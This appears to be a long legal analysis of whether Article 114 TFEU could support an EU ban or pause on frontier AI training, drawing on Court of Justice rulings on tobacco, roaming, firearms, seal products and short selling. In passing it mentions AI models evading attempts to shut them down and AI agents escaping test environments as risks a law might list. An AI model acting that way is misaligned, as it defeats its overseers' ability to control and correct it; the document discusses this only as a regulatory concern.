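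Between the two advertising cases, in 2002, the Court upheld a directive on the content and packaging of cigarettes, which British American Tobacco and Imperial Tobacco had challenged. The directive set maximum levels of tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide, required large warnings and prohibited descriptions such as "mild". As evidence that national rules would diverge, the Court cited legislation that various member states intended to pass. Slater, in *The scope of EC harmonising powers revisited?*, thought the reasoning loose. He argued that the Court inferred the directive's object from its effects, although these are separate questions, and that it accepted a related ban on exports without any evidence about the illegal trade the ban was meant to prevent.

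The case most useful to supporters of a moratorium is Vodafone (C-58/08), decided in 2010. In 2007 the EU had capped roaming charges, the prices customers pay for calls they make or receive abroad. The initial retail caps were 49 cents a minute for outgoing calls and 24 cents for incoming ones, before tax. The EU also capped the wholesale prices that operators charged each other. Vodafone and other operators argued in the English courts that Article 95, as Article 114 was then numbered, could not support price control.

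The Court upheld the caps largely because it thought governments were likely to regulate retail roaming prices in different ways. They were under pressure to act because high charges had been a problem for years, national regulators and consumer groups had complained, and existing law had not solved the problem. Retail and wholesale prices depended on each other, so separate national caps on retail prices could have squeezed some operators and disrupted competition. Consumer protection could be a decisive factor, just as health could in the tobacco cases.

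Vodafone shows that a moratorium would not strictly need a national law already in force. But in that case the Court could point to a persistent problem and to governments with an evident reason to act on it. The Advocate General, Miguel Poiares Maduro, preferred to justify the caps on roaming charges on the ground that roaming is a cross-border activity and that high prices discouraged people from using it. That ground would be of little help here, because a pause on training does not encourage anybody to trade across borders.

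### Whether the test has become a drafting guide

Critics think the legislature has learned to pass the test by using the right words. In *The Limits of Legislative Harmonization Ten Years after Tobacco Advertising*, Weatherill surveyed the decade after the 2000 judgment and found that almost every attempt to annul a harmonising measure had failed. The treaty defines the limits imprecisely, so the institutions have wide discretion. Weatherill called the result a "drafting guide" because the Court announces a formula and the legislature writes its next law around it.

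The Media Freedom Act of 2024, an EU law on media independence, illustrates this. Agence Europe's *Legal basis of Media Freedom Act is appropriate* reported that during negotiations in April 2023, the Council's lawyers accepted Article 114 as the Act's basis, provided that the text specified how certain provisions, including those on public broadcasters and media mergers, would improve the market. The lawyers were asking the drafters to explain the market benefit of rules they had already written.

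One can reasonably reply that the second tobacco directive changed the substance of the law as well as improving the preamble. The legislature dropped the bans that did not help trade and added the missing guarantee of free movement, so the Court's guidance changed what the EU prohibited. The Court has also occasionally enforced the limit since then. In 2006 it annulled the Council's approval of an agreement with the United States on airline passenger records, because the transfers concerned public security and law enforcement and so could not be based on the predecessor of Article 114.

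The critics' case is stronger on evidence than on content. The Court has rarely demanded much proof that national laws would diverge, and a competent drafter could probably write recitals on AI at least as persuasive as those on roaming. Copying the free-movement clause of 2003 would be harder, because a ban on training may leave no compliant product for the clause to protect.

### Hungary's challenge to the Media Freedom Act

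A more recent case could have tested how much explanation is enough. In July 2024, Hungary asked the Court to annul the Media Freedom Act on ten grounds, listed in the Official Journal of the European Union's notice, *Case C-486/24* (2024). In the first, Hungary argued that the Act's primary aim was to promote democracy and the rule of law, which Article 114 gives no power to do. It added that even if the aim was a market in media services, the Act did not make clear which obstacles it was meant to remove, and differences between national rules were not enough. Hungary also objected that some of the rules touched on national security and criminal law.

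Much of this could be reused to challenge a training ban, with "safety" in place of "democracy". The argument about motive is weaker, because the Court has accepted since 2000 that a non-market aim may be decisive. The complaint that nobody had identified the obstacles is more serious. It would be stronger against an AI measure than a media one, because every member state has long had its own laws on broadcasting and the press.

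The case was still pending on 27 January 2026, when the campaign group Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and academic researchers set out their observations on it (Liberties, 2026). In a separate article on the case, Liberties said the claim that the Act violates national sovereignty was untenable. Viktor Orbán's government, which had brought the case, lost the election of 12 April, and Péter Magyar became prime minister in May. *Hungary* (Wahl, 2026), a chronology of legal developments up to mid-August, records several judgments involving Hungary but neither a ruling nor a withdrawal in this case. In November the Court closed two other Hungarian cases, both about funding for Ukraine's armed forces, at Hungary's request, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI.

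The Court may therefore never decide whether Article 114 supports the Act, and it will not do so if Hungary withdraws its challenge. A judgment for the Parliament and the Council would help a moratorium only modestly, since the Act does not prohibit the activity it regulates.

### Whether national rules on frontier training differ

The premise that national rules differ looks weak for frontier training, because the best-known national measures on AI deal with other matters. Italy's AI law of 2025 made harmful deepfakes an offence and regulates the use of AI in fields such as medicine and employment, but it does not limit the size of training runs. The Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, but it was applying EU data protection law, which is the same in every member state.

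Restrictions on data centres come closer to regulating AI training. In 2022 the Dutch government barred new "hyperscale" data centres from most of the country, and around the same time Ireland's grid operator stopped accepting most new data centres near Dublin. Such rules affect where a company can train a large model, but their purpose is to save land and electricity, and they apply equally to data centres that do no AI training. If drafters cited them, they would support a common rule on where data centres can be built more readily than one on the training done in them.

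The argument would then have to rest on future divergence between national laws. The earlier cases suggest that the Court would look for a trend in national legislation (newspapers), stated plans to legislate (cigarette packaging) or sustained pressure on governments to act (roaming). Draft bills would be the best evidence. Governments must notify the Commission of many draft technical rules before adopting them, and that duty might well cover a national ban on training, so the Commission could learn of a proposed ban early.

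In autumn 2026 there was political pressure for restraint but little national law-making. The calls for restraint came mostly from EU institutions and campaigners, while the national leaders who met in Dublin backed more training capacity. A challenger would cite that meeting in court because it suggests that governments are moving in the same direction, away from a moratorium. Unless a survey of all 27 member states found little-noticed bills, the Commission would be asking the Court to predict divergent national laws on weaker evidence than it had in Vodafone.

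If a serious accident led several parliaments to debate bans of different scope, the Commission would have evidence of a trend toward divergent national laws within months. It would not need to wait for the first ban to pass.

### If two states banned training and 25 did not

Suppose that Denmark and Austria prohibit training runs above the threshold in the model measures, and the other 25 member states allow them. National rules would already differ, so supporters of an EU law would not need to predict that they will. They would still have to show how the difference affects the internal market.

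The Danish law has little effect on trade in models because it concerns only what happens in Danish data centres. A model trained in Finland or California can still enter the Danish market. In this respect the two bans resemble the rules on ashtrays, which apply locally and do not affect the product that crosses the border.

The national bans do restrict cross-border trade in computing services. A German developer can no longer rent a Danish data centre for a large training run, and the Danish operator loses all such foreign customers. The Court would probably treat this as an obstacle, so Denmark and Austria would have to justify their bans under the treaty's rules on free movement. If they failed, the bans would have to be lifted, which would remove the obstacle without any new EU law. An obstacle created by justified bans would be lawful and would remain until the EU harmonised the rules.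 Supporters of an EU moratorium therefore need the national bans to be justifiable.

The effect on competition differs by type of business. For a developer in Vienna the disadvantage may be slight, since its engineers can stay there and train models on rented machines in Finland. The Court could easily call this disadvantage remote, as it did with the advertising agencies. The argument is stronger for data-centre operators. Investors planning a site for frontier training would avoid the two countries, much as sports events moved to places that allowed tobacco sponsorship, and the suppliers and builders around those sites would lose business too. Given the scale of the planned gigafactories, the sums might well be appreciable.

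But the figures would have to be real. If no company had been planning a run above the threshold in Denmark or Austria, their bans would divert no training, and a challenger could cite a figure like Germany's 0.04% of newspaper revenue. The choice of threshold therefore affects the legal case, which its designers may overlook. If the threshold is so high that it affects only the next generation of American models, the distortion inside the EU becomes hypothetical. A lower threshold would affect more European companies and make the distortion easier to prove, but it would be politically harder to adopt.

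On these facts, the Commission would have a respectable argument about computing services and a weaker one about developers. Its case would be stronger if the two states had many large data centres. The analysis is the same for the training ban and the conditional pause, because both would replace the same national rules. A separate question is whether a common prohibition would remove the obstacle or merely spread it to the other 25 states.

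### How the AI Act affects the argument

The AI Act makes national laws on the sale of models less likely to diverge, because recital 1 rules out most further national restrictions. A national ban on selling frontier models would probably conflict with the Act, and the Commission could take a member state that adopted one to court. This weakens the usual justification for the market ban, because the legislature can hardly claim to be preventing national laws that member states are no longer free to adopt.

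The Court addressed this difficulty in Vodafone, repeating that the legislature may adapt a law that has already removed the obstacles in a field to new circumstances or new knowledge, having regard to the general interests that the treaty protects. Otherwise the EU could never tighten a safety standard once it had harmonised it. Drafters should therefore write a market ban as an amendment to the AI Act and rely on what people have learned about frontier models since 2024. They would not have to prove a new divergence between national laws, but they would still have to show that the amended Act, including the ban, served the internal market.

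By contrast, Article 2(8) leaves training before release outside the AI Act, so member states can probably still regulate it differently, and the usual argument from diverging national rules remains available. But because the legislature has not harmonised this field, its power to adapt an existing law offers much less support for a moratorium.

The three model measures therefore face different problems under the first two premises. National bans on sale would clearly obstruct trade, but the Act largely prevents them. Governments remain free to ban training, but such bans would affect trade indirectly, and few governments seem inclined to adopt them. A cautious legislature might approach a training ban in two steps. It would first bring large training runs into the Act through a modest common rule, such as a duty to report them, and then tighten that rule as evidence accumulated. The reporting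 duty would need its own market justification, though a much less ambitious one than a ban would need. It could also pre-empt national moratoria in the meantime.

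## Whether a ban can improve a market

The 2000 tobacco judgment requires an EU law to remove or prevent a problem in the internal market. On a literal reading, no ban on sales could do that, because a ban stops trade. If Denmark prohibits a product and Germany allows it, the product cannot be sold in Denmark but can still be traded between Germany and other countries that allow it. An EU-wide ban removes the difference between Danish and German law by ending that remaining trade.

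Since 2004 the Court of Justice has upheld bans on oral tobacco, flavoured cigarettes, certain semi-automatic firearms and most seal products, all under Article 114 or its predecessor. The Court explained how the ban benefited the market much better in some of these rulings than in others.

### Oral tobacco

Snus is finely ground or cut tobacco that users place between the gum and the lip. The EU banned its sale in 1992, along with other oral tobacco that people neither smoke nor chew, and repeated the ban in a 2001 directive. Sweden, where snus is traditional, obtained an exemption when it joined the EU in 1995, but had to keep it off other members' markets.

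In September 2002 the district authority in Herford, Germany, ordered the tobacco company Arnold André to stop selling three brands of snus and to recall them. The company challenged the order in court, and Swedish Match, whose snus it sold, brought a similar case in London. Advocate General Geelhoed (2004), in *Arnold André GmbH & Co. KG v Landrat des Kreises Herford*, pointed out that the ban applied to a product with few users, most of them in Sweden, while cigarettes stayed on sale. According to many scientific reports, oral tobacco was less harmful than smoking.

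The Court upheld the ban in both cases. In its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 14 December 2004* (2004) on Arnold André (C-434/02), it noted that by 1992 two member states had banned oral tobacco and a third had adopted a ban that was not yet in force. These bans hindered free movement because trade between member states made up a relatively large part of the tobacco market, and growing public awareness of the dangers of tobacco made further bans likely. The Court held that the EU could respond by requiring every state to admit a product, by attaching conditions, or by prohibiting it "provisionally or definitively". Its other *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 14 December 2004* (2004), on Swedish Match (C-210/03), added that the legislature had not misused its powers, since nobody had shown that the ban had a hidden main purpose.

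This reasoning justifies EU action but does not make clear how the ban helped trade. Part of the answer is Article 13 of the 2001 directive, a free-circulation clause that stops member states from restricting products that comply with the directive, at least for reasons the directive already covers. A manufacturer whose cigarettes met the EU's tar limits and carried the required warnings could therefore sell them in every member state. The 1998 advertising directive had no such clause, and the Court counted that against it. But no member state had been blocking cigarettes because of snus, and the Court did not suggest that the ban itself removed any barrier to trade. It upheld the ban again in 2018, in a dispute mainly about proportionality.

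Sweden's exemption is a poor model for political bargaining over AI. It has the rank of a treaty, so Geelhoed thought the Court did not have to assess whether the obstacle it created to trade could be justified. If the legislature exempted Mistral from a market ban to win French support, the exemption would appear in an ordinary regulation, and a rival could challenge it.

### Flavoured cigarettes

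The 2014 tobacco directive bans the sale of cigarettes and rolling tobacco with a "characterising flavour", a clearly noticeable smell or taste other than tobacco. Flavoured cigars and pipe tobacco remain lawful for now. Menthol cigarettes were popular enough to qualify for a longer transition, until May 2020.

Poland asked the Court to annul the ban on menthol. It argued that member states had no conflicting rules on menthol cigarettes and were unlikely to adopt any. It also argued that menthol cigarettes were a traditional product and appealed less to the young than other flavours. Romania, supporting Poland, said that menthol cigarettes had a negligible market share and that there was little trade in them between member states.

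In *Poland v. EU* (2016), case C-358/14, the Court declined to consider menthol separately. All the flavourings masked the harshness of smoke and made it easier to start and keep smoking, so the legislature could treat flavoured tobacco as one class. National rules on that class differed considerably. Some states had lists of permitted or prohibited flavourings, but the lists did not match, and other states had no specific rules.

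In *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott delivered on 23 December 2015*, Kokott had called Poland's approach "salami slicing". She also explained, as the snus judgments had not, how a ban can improve a market. In her view, the ban on flavoured tobacco was "the price for the free circulation" of ordinary tobacco. Governments accept one another's cigarettes on uniform terms, and in exchange the EU removes the kinds that do most to draw people into smoking. She added that the conditions for using Article 114 are qualitative, so it matters little how many member states have legislated.

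Part of the evidence that national laws would diverge was a set of guidelines adopted by consensus under the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, to which the EU and its member states are parties. The guidelines recommended that countries prohibit or restrict ingredients that make tobacco more palatable, including menthol. Because the guidelines were not binding and left countries a wide choice of methods, the Court concluded that member states would probably have followed them in different ways without an EU law.

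Supporters of a moratorium could use this part of the ruling. Suppose the global talks that Costa and members of the Parliament want produce a convention on AI, and its parties then recommend restricting very large training runs without specifying how. The Commission would then have evidence that national laws were likely to diverge, even if no national parliament had begun work on a bill. A political declaration without a binding treaty behind it would be weaker evidence, because the tobacco guidelines helped countries carry out duties that already bound them.

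The Court decided Philip Morris (C-547/14) on the same day as the Polish case, in *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2016). A case note, *Philip Morris Brands SARL and Others v Secretary of State for Health*, records that Article 114 supported the whole directive, including its rules on electronic cigarettes, and that member states could add packaging requirements on points the directive had not harmonised. A packet that complied with the directive was therefore not guaranteed access to every national market. The Court accepted this because the EU may harmonise in stages. Its acceptance of gaps in a free-circulation clause suggests a more forgiving approach than in 2000.

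Critics see these rulings as evidence that the market test has become weak. *Breaking through the foul and ugly mists of vapours* describes the Court's review of tobacco laws as "rather lenient", apart from the annulled advertising directive. Delhomme (2017), in *Internal Market as an Excuse*, objected that the EU was using its market powers to fight tobacco and other lifestyle risks, over which it had limited competence. Health almost certainly drove the flavour ban, but that motive alone is not a defect, and the evidence that national rules differed was solid.

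### Semi-automatic firearms

In 2017 the EU amended its firearms directive of 1991 in response to terrorism. The amendment prohibited civilians from acquiring or possessing certain weapons, including semi-automatic long guns with magazines holding more than 10 rounds and handguns with magazines holding more than 20. Member states could make exceptions for museums, collectors and target shooters. The Czech Republic, supported by Hungary and Poland, argued that the amendment served only public security, and that the treaty rules out harmonisation to prevent crime. Poland also argued that prohibiting weapons created obstacles to trade instead of removing them.

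The Court dismissed the challenge in *Czech Republic v European Parliament and Council of the European Union* (2019), case C-482/17. It assessed the amendment together with the directive it amended. The judges reasoned that the amendment might have failed if assessed alone, even though the legislature could have reached the same result by repealing the old directive and enacting a new one with the ban included. Common rules on ownership in the 1991 directive had given member states enough trust in one another to give up border checks on weapons. Those rules needed updating as the terrorist threat grew and the EU enlarged. An official evaluation had also found that member states classified some firearms differently and applied the European firearms pass, a travel document for gun owners, inconsistently.

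On this reasoning, a ban does not have to increase trade. The Court was satisfied that the legislature wanted to maintain "a limited degree of free movement" in civilian firearms. Governments might bring back their own controls if people no longer trusted the common rules, and a ban on the most dangerous weapons reduced that risk.

The ruling strengthens the case for writing a market ban as an amendment to the AI Act, even if the amendment's own reasons are almost entirely about safety. Hungary had warned that this method would let the legislature get around the limits of its powers through successive amendments. The Court's reply depended partly on the content of the 2017 amendment, which also included provisions to help trade, such as a common system for marking firearms. An amendment that consisted only of a ban would be easier to challenge. Drafters could include a rule that helps sellers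 of lawful models, such as one requiring every member state to accept the same safety evaluation.

### Seal products

With narrow exceptions, the EU has since 2009 allowed the sale of seal products only if they come from traditional hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities and contribute to their subsistence. The motive was animal welfare. Inuit organisations, fur companies and individual hunters challenged the rules and lost twice.

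The first ruling gives the most concrete account of how a ban can help trade. Shoppers cannot easily tell some seal furs, leather goods and omega-3 capsules from similar products made from other animals, and people who object to the seal hunt may avoid them all. The General Court of the European Union's *Judgment in Case T-526/10 Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami and Others v Commission* (2013) held that the ban on seal products reassured these consumers and so removed obstacles to the free movement of similar products from other animals. Several member states had also adopted or were preparing restrictions.

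AI products offer a partial parallel. A company that buys a customer-service program often does not know which model runs inside it. After a serious accident with a frontier model, buyers might avoid every product of that kind, and national authorities might restrict them all. A ban on the most dangerous models could then protect the trade in ordinary ones. But a software seller can disclose which model it uses, so a labelling rule would solve most of the problem. The Commission would also need evidence that buyers were avoiding these products.

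On appeal, the Court of Justice held in its *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber) of 3 September 2015* (2015), case C-398/13 P, that the conditions for using Article 114 must exist when the EU adopts a law, even if they did not when the Commission proposed it. The Court also held that the recitals may describe differences between national laws in general terms without naming any country, that the Commission may give details later in court, and that the affected trade need not be relatively large.

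The point about timing could matter a great deal for a moratorium. The AI Act took about three years to negotiate. The Commission could propose a ban on the limited evidence available in 2026 and rely on any national laws passed while the Parliament and the Council were negotiating. If no member state passed one, the Parliament and the Council would have to abandon the proposal or adopt a law with a weak legal basis.

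### The wider market behind each ban

In all four disputes the Court assessed the ban against a market wider than the banned product, in which lawful goods went on circulating.

| Banned product | National differences | Trade that stayed lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Oral tobacco | Bans in two states and a third about to take effect | Cigarettes and other tobacco that met EU rules |
| Flavoured cigarettes and rolling tobacco | Conflicting lists of flavourings, and no rules in some states | Unflavoured cigarettes and rolling tobacco |
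| Certain semi-automatic firearms | Different classifications and uneven use of the firearms pass | Other civilian firearms, subject to controls |
| Most seal products | Restrictions adopted or planned in several states | Look-alike goods, and products of indigenous hunts |

This reasoning is weakest in its choice of market. Almost any ban looks partial within a large enough market, and the Court has set no limit on its size. In the tobacco and firearms cases, the Court used the products that the same law already regulated. For AI, that approach would suggest general-purpose models, which the AI Act treats as a group.

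A ban must have some link to the products that remain on the market, however large that market is. The EU's 1998 ban on tobacco posters and cinema advertisements left a large lawful trade in such advertising for other goods, but did nothing to help that trade. The link was strongest for seal products, which shoppers confused with other goods, and weakest for snus.

### Emergency bans by an EU body

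The conditional pause raises a further difficulty, because it would leave the decision to stop training to an EU body, acting case by case.

The Court first accepted such a power in 1994, in *Germany v Council* (C-359/92). A product safety directive allowed the Commission to require all member states to restrict or withdraw a product for up to three months if it posed a serious and immediate risk and they disagreed about how to deal with it. The Commission could renew the measure. Germany argued that a power to approximate laws did not include decisions about individual products. The Court replied that general rules might not be enough to keep the market united, particularly in product safety. It cited this case in 2004 when it said the EU could ban products provisionally.

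The leading modern case concerns short selling. A short seller sells shares it does not own and hopes to buy them later at a lower price. In a panic, such sales can drive prices down further. During the financial crisis, national authorities took different emergency measures, and in 2012 the EU adopted a common regulation under Article 114. Its Article 28 allows the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, to prohibit or restrict short sales if they threaten the stability of the financial system. The United Kingdom had opposed this power during the negotiations and asked the Court to annul it.

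Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen agreed with the British government about the legal basis. According to the press release *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Council & Parliament* (2013), he accepted that an agency may take binding decisions under Article 114 if they contribute or amount to harmonisation. But ESMA could overrule a national authority that had considered the same danger and reached a different conclusion. He thought this replaced national decisions with an EU decision without harmonising anything. He preferred Article 352 because it requires unanimity in the Council and obliges the Commission to draw national parliaments' attention to the proposal.

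The judges disagreed in January 2014, seeing Article 28 as one part of a set of rules that gave both national authorities and ESMA the means to deal with a crisis. The European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU* (2014) reports that they held that approximation may include measures on a specific product or class of products and, "if necessary, individual measures concerning those products". The purpose was to stop member states from continuing to apply different rules.

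*The Good, the Bad, or the Ugly*, an article on EU digital finance law, objects that the Court took the regulation's market purpose largely from a carefully worded recital. That criticism seems too harsh here, since national authorities had taken conflicting measures during the crisis. Jääskinen's argument is harder to dismiss. A power to overrule a national authority secures a uniform outcome, but so would almost any transfer of decisions to the EU, and the Court did not say where approximation ends.

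### The Meroni limits on discretion

Even with the right legal basis, the EU can give an agency only limited powers. The limits come from *Meroni* (1958), in which an Italian steel company contested payments under a scrap metal scheme. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had delegated the running of the scheme to two private-law bodies. The Court held that the High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use it could supervise. It could not delegate wide discretion, because whoever exercises such discretion makes policy, and the treaties reserve policymaking to the institutions.

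The United Kingdom argued that ESMA's power involved political choices of this kind. The Court rejected the argument because the power is subject to conditions, which are set out in its press release, *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014). ESMA may act only against a threat to financial markets or stability that has cross-border implications, and only if national authorities have done nothing or too little. It must consider whether the measure will address the threat, whether traders could exploit differences between rules, and whether the harm to the market would be disproportionate. It must consult the European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that monitors the financial system, and notify the national authorities concerned. It must also review each measure at least every three months.

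Repasi (2014), in *Assessment of the Judgment of the European Court of Justice*, quotes the key finding that these powers were "precisely delineated and amenable to judicial review". *A Judicial Re-Thinking on the Delegation of Powers to European Agencies* (2019), however, concludes that the Court made the Meroni doctrine more flexible. Jääskinen, who wanted to annul Article 28 on other grounds, also considered the Meroni limits satisfied, because the legislature had made the essential value judgments.

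### A market ban with free circulation below the threshold

The draft market ban says only that no provider may sell a model above the threshold. On the reasoning in the tobacco cases it needs a second sentence, such as this one:

"Member States shall not, on grounds of systemic risk, prohibit or restrict the placing on the market of a general-purpose AI model that is below the threshold in Annex I and complies with this Regulation."

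The ban would then be the trade-off for free circulation in Kokott's sense. Developers of smaller models would gain a right they could enforce in national courts, which is firmer than the statement in recital 1 of the AI Act. The drawback for supporters of a moratorium is pre-emption, because without a safeguard clause no member state could by itself ban a smaller model that turned out to be dangerous.

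The threshold could be set by computing power or capability. A capability test would be less precise, and Poland raised a similar objection to the definition of a characterising flavour, arguing that national authorities would apply it inconsistently. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that the Commission could decide doubtful cases and set a common procedure. The directive also provided for an expert panel, and the AI Act's scientific panel could do similar work for models. Kokott also accepted that the flavour ban would achieve less if smokers could switch to menthol. For the same reason, drafters might extend the market ban to a slightly smaller model derived from a prohibited one.

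A challenger would compare this ban with the 1998 directive, which would have ended nearly all tobacco advertising, rather than with the bans on snus and menthol cigarettes. Snus had few users outside Sweden, and smokers who lost menthol cigarettes could still buy ordinary ones. The most capable AI models, however, are the ones that many customers most want, and other companies build products on them. Banning the whole top tier might end the most valuable part of the trade. The free-circulation clause would free little trade in return, because the AI Act already keeps national markets open to smaller models.

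This objection is serious, but the 1998 directive failed only partly because of its breadth. Unlike posters and ashtrays, models cross borders constantly, and the new clause would add the guarantee of free movement that the directive lacked. The firearms ruling also suggests that an amendment may preserve an existing market without enlarging it.

Much therefore depends on the threshold. The market ban would probably pass this part of the test if customers could still choose among useful models from several developers. If the threshold caught nearly every model businesses wanted to buy, little of the wider market would remain. A threshold set at a fixed amount of computing power could leave enough choice at first but catch nearly all of these models later, as developers trained larger ones, so the law should require regular review.

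Setting the threshold just above the most capable model already on sale would make the ban resemble the snus ban. Oral tobacco was new to most national markets, and in Swedish Match the Court accepted that this justified treating it more strictly than chewing tobacco. A ban limited to future models would take nothing away from existing customers. But it would have a disadvantage in court, because no member state obstructs trade in a model that does not yet exist, so the case would rest entirely on predictions about national laws.

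### What a conditional pause would need

As drafted, the conditional pause would probably fail. It lets an EU body refuse authorisation or suspend training without stating any criteria, which is the kind of open discretion that *Meroni* forbids. The suspension power could follow the short-selling regulation more closely:

"The competent Union body may suspend a training run above the threshold in Annex I for up to three months if an independent evaluation finds a capability listed in Annex II, the risk extends to more than one Member State, and the national authority has not adequately addressed it."

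The legislature would make the political choices in Annex II, where it might list abilities such as guiding an untrained person through making a biological weapon or evading attempts to shut the model down. The EU body would then decide whether a model had a listed ability, a technical finding that a court can review. The law should require the body to consult the scientific panel, hear the company and give reasons. Each suspension should lapse unless a fresh evaluation supports renewal. Three months is the limit in the product-safety directive and the longest interval between reviews in the short-selling regulation, so the six months in the original draft would need a special justification or a review halfway through.

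Evaluators cannot test a model before its training begins, so to stop a run at the outset, the body would have to rely on tests of an earlier model and a forecast of what more computing power would add. The law could expressly allow this, but the wider the forecast, the harder it would be to describe the decision as applying fixed criteria.

The authorisation requirement needs a different precedent, because the pause would prohibit training until the EU body approved it, whereas short selling stays lawful until an authority intervenes. In *Alliance for Natural Health* (C-154/04), decided in 2005, the Court upheld such a system for food supplements, which allowed manufacturers to use only the vitamins and minerals on an EU list. The Court required that companies be able to apply for additions to the list, receive an answer within a reasonable time, and challenge a refusal in court. It also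 said that the authorities could refuse only after fully assessing the health risk, using the most reliable scientific data available. An EU body that left applications for training runs unanswered would breach those conditions.

Giving the decision to the Commission, which includes the AI Office, would reduce the risk under Meroni. The Meroni limits developed as a restriction on delegating to outside bodies, and the treaties expressly allow the Commission to receive implementing powers. The legislature would still have to settle the essential political questions itself. Companies might object that the Commission is badly placed to decide when the gigafactories should stand idle, because it is promoting them.

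The best argument against the conditional pause starts from Jääskinen's opinion. ESMA acted as a last resort within a system in which national authorities already had harmonised powers over short sales. No comparable system exists for AI training. An EU body that suspended training runs would have no national decisions to coordinate, and it could make a temporary suspension permanent by renewing it indefinitely. Drafters could meet much of this objection by first requiring every member state to give an authority the power to suspend large training runs on common criteria. The EU body would intervene only if that authority failed to act. This would be slower in an emergency, but it would look much more like approximation of laws.

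A training moratorium would still differ from these precedents because a company may train a model that it never intends to offer to anyone, whereas a short sale is a market transaction and the 1994 case concerned products that people could buy.

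## Whether Article 114 reaches the making of a model

A law on frontier models can restrict selling a model, making one for sale, or doing research that may never lead to a sale. The market ban covers only selling, while the training ban and the conditional pause cover the other two activities.

Article 114 does not mention production or research, but the Court of Justice has accepted two reasons for using it to regulate how companies make things. A production rule may prevent people from evading a valid ban on sales, and common production rules may remove cost differences that distort competition. The legislature has also used the article to regulate laboratories, but the Court has given much less guidance on that use.

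### Cigarettes made only for export

In Tobacco Advertising I, the European Court of Justice accepted that a rule that does not itself help trade may stand, but only if it is "necessary" to stop people from circumventing a valid prohibition. Two years later, the Court held that a limit on what factories could produce met this condition.

The 2001 tobacco directive allowed at most 10 milligrams of tar, 1 milligram of nicotine and 10 milligrams of carbon monoxide per cigarette. The limits covered cigarettes "manufactured in the Member States" as well as those on sale there, so a factory in the EU could not make stronger ones even if it exported them all. The *Opinion of Advocate General Geelhoed* (2002) pointed out that this set the directive apart from other EU laws on product requirements.

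Germany had brought its own challenge to the directive but missed the deadline, so it argued its case in proceedings that tobacco companies had started in London. It said that the manufacturing limit was in effect an export ban and could not help the internal market, because nearly all cigarettes smuggled into the EU came from factories outside it. It also said that smugglers wanted to avoid tax and that the remedy was better border control. Luxembourg said that the danger of illegal re-imports was only theoretical and that the facts contradicted it.

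The Court accepted much of this but still upheld the limit. In *The Queen v Secretary of State for Health* (2002), case C-491/01, known as British American Tobacco, it conceded that nobody could say precisely how many EU-made cigarettes smugglers brought back, and that tax was their main motive. But it reasoned that cigarettes lend themselves to illegal trade, and that letting EU factories make products that nobody could lawfully sell in the EU would probably increase the risk of fraud. It added that once stronger cigarettes disappeared from the shops, smokers accustomed to them might buy them illegally.

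This is the best precedent for a training ban. The evidence of smuggling was thin, as Slater complained, and the Court loosened its wording from 2000, when it had asked whether the production rule was necessary to prevent circumvention. It now asked whether that was the rule's "purpose". The change may have been accidental, since Geelhoed's summary of the 2000 judgment kept the word "necessary", and a challenger would insist on the stricter version.

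The manufacturing limit was ancillary to a limit on sales, and the directive set the same figures for both in the same article. A training ban defended in this way would need a valid market ban to protect, and its threshold should not be lower than the market ban's. If the Court annulled the market ban, the training ban would lose this defence because there would be nothing left to circumvent. Separate laws would otherwise be the best protection against losing both bans, but this dependence makes them risky. Putting the bans in two articles of a single law would be a reasonable compromise.

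The Court read the ban on words such as "light" and "mild" more narrowly, applying it only to packets sold in the EU. Misleading labels did not necessarily threaten the market as seriously as cigarettes over the limits, and nothing in the directive suggested that the legislature wanted the ban to cover exports. The limits, by contrast, were supported by a recital on exports, which said that rules were needed so that the internal-market provisions "are not undermined". A training ban would need a similar recital, preferably explaining how a model that nobody offers in the EU might still reach customers there.

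### Equal conditions for pigment factories

The other reason for regulating production comes from the dispute over waste from the titanium dioxide industry. Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, and making it produces acidic waste. The 1989 directive banned some factories from discharging certain kinds of waste and set limits for others, but it did not restrict the pigment itself.

In *Commission of the European Communities v Council of the European Communities* (1991), case C-300/89, the European Court of Justice reasoned that environmental and health rules can burden companies, so competition "may be appreciably distorted" if those rules differ between countries. A law that aligns production conditions in a particular industry to remove such distortions therefore serves the internal market. The Court found the environmental aim inseparable from the market aim, and it chose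 the internal-market article partly because that article already required a high level of environmental protection. The EU adopted replacement rules on that basis in December 1992, according to *Titanium dioxide* (2022), part of a guide by the Institute for European Environmental Policy.

Supporters of a training ban will find this judgment useful because the harm in the case came from production. A factory polluted the sea whether or not anybody bought its pigment, just as an AI agent can escape from a test environment whether or not its developer sells the model. The argument also works without a market ban.

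But the distortion argument, unlike the circumvention argument, requires national rules on training that differ, or soon will, and that impose appreciably different costs. No member state is known to restrict large training runs, so a challenger would ask what distortion the EU was removing.

A training ban would also be an unusual way to equalise conditions, because developers could not comply and still make the same product unless better methods achieved the same capability with less computing power. Pigment factories could treat their waste and go on making the same pigment. Geelhoed read the 2000 judgment as saying that the EU may not correct a distortion of competition "by restricting even further competition within the whole Community". The best reply is to define the industry broadly, as the development of general-purpose models. Developers would then still compete on equal terms below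 the threshold, and the law would prohibit the largest training runs as the directive prohibited the worst discharges.

The Court limited the Titanium Dioxide ruling in 1993, when it upheld a general waste directive under the environmental article because the directive harmonised market conditions only incidentally. Germany relied on the 1993 judgment in its challenge to the tobacco advertising directive. A training ban is closer to Titanium Dioxide in one respect, since it concerns a single industry. But if the ban's recitals dealt almost entirely with catastrophic risk and mentioned developers' costs only in passing, a challenger could fairly call the harmonisation incidental.

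### Existing laws on testing, research and manufacture

EU laws have restricted several activities that take place before a sale or without one. Their preambles cite the following treaty articles, given in today's numbering.

| Law | What it restricts before any sale | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetics directive as amended in 2003, now the 2009 cosmetics regulation | Animal tests of cosmetics and their ingredients | Article 114 |
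| REACH, the 2006 chemicals regulation | Manufacture and use of listed substances | Article 114 |
| Laboratory animals directive, 2010 | Experiments on live animals, including basic research | Article 114 |
| Directive on releasing genetically modified organisms, 2001 | Field trials | Article 114 |
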